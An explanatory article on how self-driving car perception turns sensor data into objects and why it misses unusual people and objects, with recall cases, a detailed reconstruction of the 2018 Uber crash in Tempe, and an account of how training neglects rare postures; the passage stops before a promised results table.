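# Why self-driving cars miss unexpected objects and people, by day and by night

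## How does a self-driving car turn sensor readings into objects?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes based on what its sensors measure. The term covers two kinds of product, which differ in who has to catch a mistake. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as on the mapped streets of one city, and nobody on board has to watch the road. The robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, and of Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, use an ADS. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it and take over when it errs. Waymo makes the same distinction when it points out that much of what companies promote as "self-driving" is driver assistance. If driver-assistance software misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver can still brake, but in a robotaxi with nobody watching the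 road, only another piece of software can.

Both products depend on machine learning. Engineers run a program on a very large number of pictures of pedestrians and adjust it until its answers match the correct ones, rather than writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. This works well for people who resemble those in the pictures, but problems arise with people or objects that don't. These problems can begin at several stages of processing, so it helps to follow one ordinary pedestrian through the system first.

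### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

A woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph (13.4 metres per second). Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in roughly 13 metres. That leaves the car 27 metres, or two seconds, to go from the first sensor reading to braking.

Cameras record colour and texture, which the car needs for reading signs and telling a red light from a green one. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to each point they hit. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and works better than a camera in rain and fog. The sixth-generation Waymo system carries 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). These sensors produce only large arrays of brightness values, distances and speeds, with nothing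 to mark where a pedestrian ends and the parked van behind them begins.

Finding the woman requires both detection and classification. Detection registers that something is there and where it is, while classification assigns it to one of a fixed list of categories, such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. One neural network often does both at once. For the woman, it outputs a box with a position and a size, a label, and a score. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that this output leaves out context from the scene that later stages could have used. For example, the image may show that she is looking at her phone, but the output doesn't include that information.

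Each box describes an object at one instant. Tracking links an object's boxes over time to give it a position history and a velocity. With ten readings a second, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between readings. That can be less than the error in the box's position, so the software needs several linked detections to estimate the person's velocity reliably. If the link breaks, the software may have to restart the history, which mattered in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

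The software uses the track to estimate where she will go next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this stage, path prediction, as a forecast of every nearby road user's movement over several seconds. The forecast depends on the label, because pedestrians, cyclists and cars move differently, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong predicted path. A planning module then picks a trajectory for the car that avoids the predicted ones, and a control module converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Because each stage uses the previous stage's output, a small early mistake can, as Kapse notes, cascade into a wrong path and a collision.

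### Training, scores and thresholds

The network in the middle of this chain begins as millions of adjustable numbers with roughly random values. Annotators draw boxes around the pedestrians in recorded images and label them. For each example, the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for every category, and the training software computes a penalty, typically the negative logarithm of the score for the correct category. A score of 0.9 for "pedestrian" gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The software then shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over many images.

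The list of categories is fixed after training, so researchers call this kind of network a closed-set classifier. In a common design, the scores for all the categories must add up to 1, so the network assigns anything in the road to something on the list, sometimes to a catch-all "other" or to "background". *SDAC* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a network trained without a bus category labelled an image of a white bus, lying on its side straight ahead, as background buildings.

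The score expresses the detector's confidence that a box contains a pedestrian, and the software discards any box that scores below a set threshold. On a hypothetical test drive past 100 pedestrians, a threshold of 0.5 might keep boxes around 90 of them, plus 5 around shadows and signposts. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 might keep 97 of the pedestrians, but also 60 false boxes. No threshold can eliminate both missed pedestrians and false boxes, because some shadows score higher than some people. Only better sensing or a better network can separate their scores.

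One can write down where the threshold ought to sit. Let p be the probability that the box holds a person in the car's path, M the cost of failing to brake for one, and F the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is worth it when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, that is, when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake when the chance of a real obstacle is at least one in a thousand. This would justify a very low threshold if the score were a trustworthy probability and F were always small. But a network's score comes from fitting its training examples, and for an object unlike them, the score may not match any real frequency.

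F is not always small, either. In April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle with a safety driver braked unnecessarily hard in Las Vegas for a cyclist riding beside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind, according to the chronology in a recall file at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This was an overreaction to a real cyclist, but phantom braking, which means braking for a hazard that does not exist, poses the same danger to whoever is following.

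### Four errors that look alike from the street

When a self-driving car hits something or drives where it should not, the failure may have happened at any of several stages, and the stage determines what engineers have to fix. Manufacturers describe safety defects to NHTSA in public filings. These filings are short and written by the company, so they contain little detail about how the software works, but they usually indicate which stage failed.

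Sometimes the software never detects a hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 Zoox robotaxis whose software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. The software can also detect a person and then lose track of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how Zoox's software could lose track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user right beside a stationary car before the car moved off. The effect on the planning stage is the same as if the person had never been detected.

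The overturned bus is an example of an object that was detected but misclassified, or at least the equivalent in a network that labels pixels instead of drawing boxes. A related but less obvious error led to a Waymo recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, the perception software could detect a pole within the boundaries of the road but assign it too low a "damage score". If the map also lacked a hard road edge there and the pole stood in the intended path, the car could hit it.

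A self-driving car can also label an object correctly but mispredict how it will move. On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas encountered a passenger car approaching slowly from the side. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the other car would proceed, but the car stopped and the two collided. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction". In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car made contact with a pickup truck, a familiar object that was moving in an unusual way because a tow vehicle was pulling it backwards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* attributes the risk to incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion.

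Finally, a car can detect an object and predict its movement correctly but still fail to respond properly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it possibly could not cross. Because the car has detected the water, and standing water takes little prediction, neither step explains the failure.

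An outside observer often cannot tell these errors apart. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones at speed: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Training the software on more pictures of traffic cones might help it recognise the zones but would not correct its priorities.

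### Dangerous is not the same as unfamiliar

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, and its summary said she had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports a somewhat different account, taken from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, in which the girl got out of the last car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it. The Board gives the robotaxi's speed as 17 mph. According to Waymo's own *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her.

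If Waymo's account is right, the network could recognize the girl, but the car had too little distance to stop. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car doing 17 mph needs about four metres to stop, plus whatever it covers before the brakes take effect. The obvious remedy is to drive more slowly past a row of cars outside a school. Extra training images of children would help little.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, build their argument on this difference. A pedestrian jumping out from behind a car is for them a "risky but known" scenario, hard because the view is blocked and time is short. They reserve the term corner case for a sensor reading x with correct label y such that

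P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. Such a case may be *semantic*, when a new kind of object appears in an otherwise ordinary scene, or *covariate*, when the objects are familiar but the whole input has shifted, as fog shifts it for a network that trained only in clear weather. On this definition a corner case belongs to a particular network and its data. Add foggy images to the training set, and fog stops being one. Schmidt and colleagues complain that an older, example-based scheme lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although automated systems from BMW and Daimler operate in nothing else.

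The definition is hard to apply because no two camera images are identical. Taken literally, every new image has a probability near zero, so the result depends on how one measures similarity. The definition still helps separate how dangerous a scene is from how far it is from the training data, which people often confuse.

The wider field uses looser terms. Out-of-distribution (OOD) means unlike the data a model was trained on. An edge case is a situation so rare that the system has had hardly any training or testing on it. Ed Olson, who heads the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. The two terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. Fog is too common in many cities to be an edge case there, but it is OOD for a network trained on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street images that contains no bad weather.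 Difficulty alone doesn't make a situation OOD or an edge case. Tech Brew notes that the trouble Waymo's cars have had with school buses often doesn't count as an edge case, because school buses are everywhere.

The long tail refers to the many kinds of events that are each rare but together happen regularly. Waymo (2026) writes that its fleet regularly encounters "one-in-a-million events", as one would expect of cars that together drive millions of miles a week.

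### When one network does the whole job

The chain of separate stages is called the *modular* design. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the early industry used one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and a third to notice green lights. The company now calls this arrangement unmaintainable at scale. Developers have moved towards *end-to-end* systems, which are trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path. The main reason is that improving one module does not necessarily improve the driving. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers may tune a detector to a measure of accuracy only weakly related to good driving. Such a measure may, for example, give equal credit for detecting a pedestrian on the far pavement and one in the car's lane.

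In its narrowest sense, "end-to-end" describes a network that turns camera images straight into steering commands. Most current systems don't fit that definition. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if it is trained to optimize the final driving action or path, whatever its intermediate structure. Waymo's research head, Dragomir Anguelov, similarly says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the term refers to a way of training in which error signals run backwards through the entire network, and that the network can still have parts.

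Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three parts. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data to produce objects and richer learned features. A slower vision-language model, which processes images and text, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, present their systems as single networks, though Understanding AI suspects the differences are smaller than either side admits.

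A network that goes from pixels to a path can make the same four errors. It can fail to register the woman at the kerb, confuse her with a lamp post, misjudge where she is heading, or represent all this correctly and still produce a path through her. But it is harder for engineers to find out which error happened. With explicit objects, Understanding AI explains, engineers can compare the encoder's output with what was really in the scene. Without them, engineers have no list of objects to inspect. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) reports that some end-to-end methods leave out the intermediate steps altogether, while others learn object detection as an auxiliary task. Engineers can inspect the auxiliary output, but it does not prove that the path depended on it.

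Waymo adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits, traffic law and the risk of collision. The company says the explicit objects from its main model help make this check possible, so a pedestrian missing from those objects could be missing from the check too. Waymo also lists independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the primary system does not respond. How much they help with an unfamiliar pedestrian depends on whether their sensors and training differ enough from the primary system's to detect someone it misses.

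## What did the software see before the 2018 crash in Tempe?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. According to Green's *Death By Uber 1*, she was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving vehicle. Because the car was a test vehicle, an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

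The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. Some articles still use the slightly different figures in the 2018 preliminary report. According to Urbanism Next's summary of that report, *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, the sensors first registered her about 6 seconds before impact, and the software determined that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds, which the final report changed to 1.2.

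### A vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle

Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The table below is based on the car's recorded data, which the NTSB published. The last column gives the car's estimated distance from the point of impact, based on the recorded speeds. These estimates are within about three metres of the two distances that the investigators give.

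| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Metres left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 110 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Static | 102 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | 82 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 76 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Left lane and static by turns | 74 to 52 |
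| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | 50 |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | 48 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | 28 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | 22 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | 4 |

The car slowed by a few miles per hour in the last seconds because it was about to turn right at the next intersection, not because of Herzberg.

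The software first placed her partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact. It classified her as a static object and planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking from left to right, so this plan would have steered the car towards where she was heading. Three-tenths of a second later she was fully in the car's path, the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

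Darkness may have made the pedestrian harder to classify. She becomes visible on the recording from the system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. But lidar supplies its own light, and it had been measuring her position since 5.2 seconds before impact.

### How the label decided the path

After classifying an object, the software assigned it a goal typical of its category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of driving along that lane. The software then used the goal and the object's position history to generate several possible paths.

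Each time the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate her velocity from a single position. The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other" and treated them as static. It did not count such an object as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

Because of these rules, the software predicted for most of the five seconds that Herzberg would either stay still in the next lane or travel along it. Neither prediction had her entering the car's lane, so neither required the car to brake.

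The lost history is the best-known part of this failure, but the table suggests there were others. The software kept the label "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. Herzberg walked nearly two metres sideways in that time, yet the software still predicted a path straight along the left lane. The NTSB cautions that the prediction depended on numerous factors beyond those in its table, so we can't tell exactly how the software weighed them. Still, it seems to have given more weight to the goal of following the lane than to a second of sideways movement. A steady "other" label wouldn't have helped either, because the software treated "other" objects as static.

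The lidar was tracking one person moving at a walking pace, so her earlier positions were still correct when the classifier gave her a new label. Discarding old positions can make sense when a label changes for a different reason, because the tracker has jumped from one object to another. The old positions would then give a false velocity.

### Could the software recognise a jaywalker?

The popular explanation is the headline of a Transport Topics article, *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers*. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports more specifically that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

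Both articles draw on documents the investigators released before the final report. One of them, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, states that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report repeats this almost word for word in its account of the crash data. Anyone reading only that passage could reasonably conclude that the software was unable to label a jaywalker as a pedestrian.

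The final report's description of path prediction doesn't fit the conclusion that the software could label people as pedestrians only near crosswalks. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it might still predict from their observed velocity that they would cross midblock, provided that it continually detected them and classified them as pedestrians.

According to the NTSB's later analysis, the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. A consistent track and a consistent "pedestrian" label could partly make up for this by allowing it to predict a midblock crossing, but it had neither for Herzberg. The press version therefore overstates the flaw. The investigators don't explain why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, saying only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated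 driving system.

Pedestrians crossing midblock were a common sight for Uber's test operators. The company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for such encounters. The median at the crash site even had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. Yet the software's list of goals did not include crossing midblock.

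### The last moment to brake

The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. At 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres per second, the usual formula gives a stopping distance of

v² / 2a = 19.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres.

This assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration may change, to 5 metres per second cubed. Building up to full braking therefore took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds. During this time t, with the jerk limit written as j, the car would cover

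vt − jt³/6 = 27.7 − 2.3 ≈ 25.4 metres

and slow by only 4.9 metres per second. Stopping from the remaining 14.9 metres per second takes another 15.9 metres. The total is about 41 metres, nearly half as much again as the simple formula gives.

The car could still have stopped until about 2.2 seconds before impact, when it was 41 metres away. The last table entry before that point is at 2.5 seconds, when the car had 48 metres left and the software had just predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. By the next entry, 1.5 seconds before impact, the car had 28 metres left and needed about 40. Without the jerk limit it would have needed about 27, which is too close to 28 to tell whether it would have stopped in time.

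### What a plain tracker could have predicted

Suppose the software had ignored the labels and simply linked Herzberg's positions over time. How soon could it have predicted the collision?

The answer depends on her walking speed. Green calculates 6.3 feet per second from the lane widths and the police measurement of the point of impact. The same point of impact, combined with the positions and road width in the NTSB's final report, gives about 5.6 feet per second (1.7 metres per second). The lower speed fits the record better, because it puts her at the edge of the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and at the edge of the car's lane about 1.4 seconds before, close to her positions at those times in the investigators' findings and the car's data.

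By 4.2 seconds before impact, lidar had tracked her for one second, in which she had moved 1.7 metres to the right. She was then 4.7 metres from the car's lane, and the car was about 4.1 seconds away at its current speed. A tracker projecting her path at the same speed would have her walk another 7 metres in that time, putting her 2.3 metres inside the 4.1-metre-wide lane when the car arrived.

Measurement error would not have changed this much. If the first and last positions were each wrong by 20 centimetres in opposite directions, the speed would be off by 0.4 metres per second and the prediction by about 1.6 metres, which would still put her in the lane. The car had 82 metres left at that point, and a steady deceleration of about 2.4 metres per second squared, a third of the maximum the software allowed, would have stopped it.

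A car that always assumed people would keep walking would brake needlessly for pedestrians who walk up to a kerb and stop, which is a good reason to predict goals as well. But Herzberg had already left the kerb and was crossing traffic lanes when the radar first detected her.

### One second without braking

Once the software registered an emergency, another rule delayed its response. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required more braking or more jerk than its limits allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this *action suppression* and told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the suppression began.

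After that second, if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, but would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. In the preliminary report, Uber had said more simply that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control.

For something solid in the lane, the rule almost guaranteed that the car would never brake hard, because a real obstacle rarely gets easier to avoid while a car drives towards it for a second. When the suppression began, Herzberg was about 22 metres away, and stopping in time would have required steady braking at 8.4 metres per second squared. That was above Uber's limit but below the 9 that police measured for the car on that road. When the suppression ended, she was less than 4 metres away, and stopping in time would have required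 more than 40, which is beyond any road car.

The inequality in the previous section, p > F / (F + M), shows why Uber might have accepted this. M, the harm done when the software fails to brake, is small only while an operator is watching and will brake for any real hazard. Under that condition, it makes sense for the software to wait for better evidence.

Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only slightly. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under the same jerk limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

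### Would Volvo's own brakes have prevented it?

The XC90 came from the factory with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that Uber gave a similar explanation, saying that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber could not, at the time, build its system on top of Volvo's braking.

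Volvo later simulated how its own automatic emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, changing her walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop completely. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

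The simulation probably overstates how well the system would have performed. It assumed ideal sensors, which recognised her as a hazard from 50 metres away, and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. According to the NTSB, the AEB's pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph and could cut the speed by at most 28 mph. The car was doing slightly more than 43 mph, and slowing from there to below 10 mph takes a cut of more than 33 mph.

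Track tests are better evidence, because they use real sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, and it avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. The investigators concluded that the AEB might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe, which seems fair. Uber turned the AEB off without matching its abilities, and so removed a second chance to brake that didn't depend on how Uber's software labelled objects.

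### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock. Uber removed action suppression in stages and allowed hard braking even when it would only make a collision less severe. It also raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. At 44.3 mph, that would shorten the stopping distance from about 41 metres to 31. Volvo's AEB stayed on during automated driving, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command took priority.

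Uber then ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers already knew. The test shows that the new software could handle this crash, but it is much weaker evidence that the software could handle pedestrians in unfamiliar situations.

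Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression. But a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so fewer situations require hard braking. The result doesn't show how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at its old speed.

### The probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, rather than any of these software faults. It found that she had failed to do so because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It also listed three contributing failings at Uber, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine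 that rarely fails. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The evidence of distraction is strong. Video shows the operator looking down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The final glance lasted from 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. Records from the streaming service show that her phone was playing a television programme throughout the trip. But Green reports that she said she was only listening to the programme, and was looking at a different phone to follow work messages from Uber.

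The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. A night-time visibility test at the site supports this estimate, although Green argues in *Death By Uber Part 2* that many ordinary drivers would still have hit her. The estimate is cautious about braking. The investigators put the last chance to stop about two seconds before impact because a full stop from 44 mph takes 2.1 seconds, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed. A full-force stop takes about 21 metres, and the car still had that much road 1.2 seconds before impact.

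Green also objects to the NTSB's choice of cause. The agency writes that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it fails less often. Green argues that the NTSB contradicts this analysis by putting the operator first among the causes. Uber had made her task harder. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the camera recordings that would have revealed phone use. According to Streetsblog USA, the company acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be.

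The finding against the operator is defensible, because watching television at the wheel is more than a lapse of vigilance. But the operator's inattention explains only why nobody caught the software's error, not why the software made it. As for the software, the investigators found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known limits, including its failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

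## Why are people in unusual places, postures or outlines missed?

In Tempe, Uber's lidar measured a woman's position for five seconds as she pushed a bicycle, while the software kept changing its label for her. Such errors arise partly from what a detector learns from its labelled examples. Training strengthens whatever image features help to separate pedestrians from everything else. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) explains that the early layers of image networks respond to simple edges and textures, and deeper layers to parts of objects and finally to whole objects. The useful features include a person's outline, size and surroundings, and their motion if the software processes several frames together. All of these features work for most people on most streets.

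### What a detector learns from examples

Most pedestrians in street images are upright, so the typical outline is narrow and vertical, with a head and two legs. If someone pushes a bicycle or a cart, their outline merges with it, and wheels and frame fill much of the box around them. A wheelchair user is lower and wider, with wheels where the network would normally find legs. A costume can cover the head and limbs, and a parked car can hide everything below the waist.

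Some pedestrian detectors cannot fit a box around a person lying on the ground, because they predict only the person's height and give the box the fixed proportions of someone standing. Detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes from lidar data often have a similar limit. Gong and colleagues point out that these detectors commonly record only which way a box faces and assume a flat world, so the box can turn left or right but cannot tip over.

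Size matters because a small figure gives the network few pixels to work with. For a simple camera, the height of a person in the image is

h = f × H / Z,

where H is the person's real height, Z is the distance and f is the focal length in pixels. The simulated camera that Gong and colleagues used is 2,048 pixels wide with a 110-degree view, which makes f about 717. An adult 1.75 metres tall is then 50 pixels high at 25 metres. A child of 1.1 metres is 32 pixels high at that distance, and a person lying down, whose body rises perhaps 30 centimetres above the road, is only 9. Real cars also carry cameras with a narrower view, which make distant people larger, but the proportions stay the same.

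Motion helps a car detect someone who walks at an ordinary pace with swinging legs. It helps less with a wheelchair user, who moves smoothly, or with a driver standing beside a broken-down car on a motorway, who may not move at all. The training images probably also contain very few people on motorways.

A network does not have to rely on an object's surroundings to recognise it. According to Schmidt and colleagues, a known object in an unusual location behaves like an unknown object if the model depends on location, but is not a corner case if it doesn't. Huang and colleagues give the example of a tree that has fallen across a road, which belongs to a familiar category, vegetation, and is abnormal only in its position. A person on a motorway is abnormal in the same way, so whether the network recognises them depends on how much it learned to identify pedestrians by the pavements and crosswalks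 around them.

### How location shifts the odds

Using location is often sensible, because the same vague shape is more likely to be a person at a crosswalk than in the middle of a block. Bayes' rule describes how to combine the two kinds of evidence:

odds after seeing the image = odds before × strength of the image evidence.

Suppose the image of a shape ahead is 20 times as likely if the shape is a pedestrian as if it is something else. At a crosswalk, the odds of a pedestrian might be 1 to 5 before the software considers the image. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Midblock, the starting odds might be 1 to 200, so the same image gives odds of 1 to 10, a probability of 0.09. If the software discards detections with a probability below 0.3, it keeps the one at the crosswalk and discards the one midblock. To reach 0.3 midblock, the factor of 20 would have to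 be about 86.

These numbers are invented, and networks only approximate the calculation. A network doesn't store the starting odds as a separate setting that an engineer could look up or switch off. The same weights process the person and the pavement together.

The 0.09 in the example is correct if the starting odds are right, since one in eleven such shapes is then a person. The error is to ignore a shape with that probability. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the first section's example, the car should brake at a probability of 0.001, and 0.09 is far above that. On a motorway, starting odds of 1 to 10,000 would give a probability of about 0.002, which is still enough. But hard braking is more dangerous in fast traffic. If a miss there is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the car needs a probability of about 0.01 to brake, so on these figures it should ignore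 the shape.

The starting odds can also be wrong for a particular street. Uber's operators routinely met people crossing midblock on their test routes, so odds of 1 to 20 might have been more realistic there than an average of 1 to 200. With the same image evidence, those odds would raise the probability from 0.09 to 0.50.

More frames should help, but less than independent images would. A second, independent image with evidence of 20 to 1 would multiply the midblock odds of 1 to 10 by 20, giving 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are not independent, because if the outline of a person with a cart confuses the network in one frame, it will probably confuse it in the next.

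### Why training neglects rare postures

Training reduces the total penalty over all examples, so a rare kind of pedestrian has little influence on the network. Suppose 100 of 100,000 labelled pedestrians are lying down, and the network gives them a score of 0.1 and the upright ones 0.9. With the logarithmic penalty from the first section, the upright pedestrians add about 10,500 to the total and those lying down add about 230.

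Recognising every person on the ground perfectly would therefore reduce the total by 2%. Raising the score for upright pedestrians from 0.90 to 0.92 would reduce it by about 2,200, nearly ten times as much. A large network may have room to learn both, but training pushes it far more strongly to improve on upright pedestrians. The problem also barely shows in overall accuracy, because missing all 100 people on the ground lowers the detection rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

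Engineers can change the weighting. One method, known from the detector RetinaNet, multiplies each penalty by (1 − s)², where s is the score for the correct category, so examples that the network already handles well count for almost nothing. In the example above, the upright pedestrians' contribution falls to about 105 and that of the people lying down to about 187, so the rare group now makes up almost two-thirds of the total. However, the method also gives more weight to examples that annotators labelled wrongly, and no weighting helps if the training data contain nobody lying down.

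### When the background does the work

During training, a network can learn to use any feature that reduces its errors, including features that have nothing to do with people. If nearly all labelled pedestrians are on pavements and crosswalks, kerbs and white stripes help predict where pedestrians are, and the network may come to rely on them. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Ordinary tests often fail to expose it because engineers commonly split one collection of recordings into training and test images, so the test pedestrians appear in the same kinds of places.

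Beery, Van Horn and Perona demonstrated the effect with wildlife cameras in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). These cameras stay in one place, so each has a constant background. The networks performed very well on new images from the cameras they had trained on, but much worse on images of the same species from other locations.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos tested context more directly in *The Elephant in the Room* (2018). They cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in another. In their best-known example, a detector found an elephant in a living room at some positions and missed it at others, and the elephant's presence also changed the labels of other objects in the room. The unfamiliar setting may not explain all of this, because a pasted object also has unnatural edges and lighting, and either could cause errors.

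An unusual posture can cause errors even when the setting doesn't change. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2019) tested a standard image classifier on images of rotated three-dimensional models of familiar objects, such as a school bus. The classifier recognised the objects in their normal position but got 97% of the possible poses wrong. Few of those poses would occur on a road, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a car will make such mistakes. But it does show that a network trained on photographs of an object mostly the right way up may recognise that object in only a narrow range of poses.

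### People lying on the road

Gong and colleagues ran a simulator test that was closer to driving. They trained several networks on 1,861 clear-weather images in which every person was standing, then tested them on accident scenes with an overturned vehicle and a person lying directly in the car's path. The table gives the results for two networks that label every pixel. Each score is the number of pixels the network correctly labelled as a person, as a percentage of all the pixels that it labelled as a person or that really showed one.

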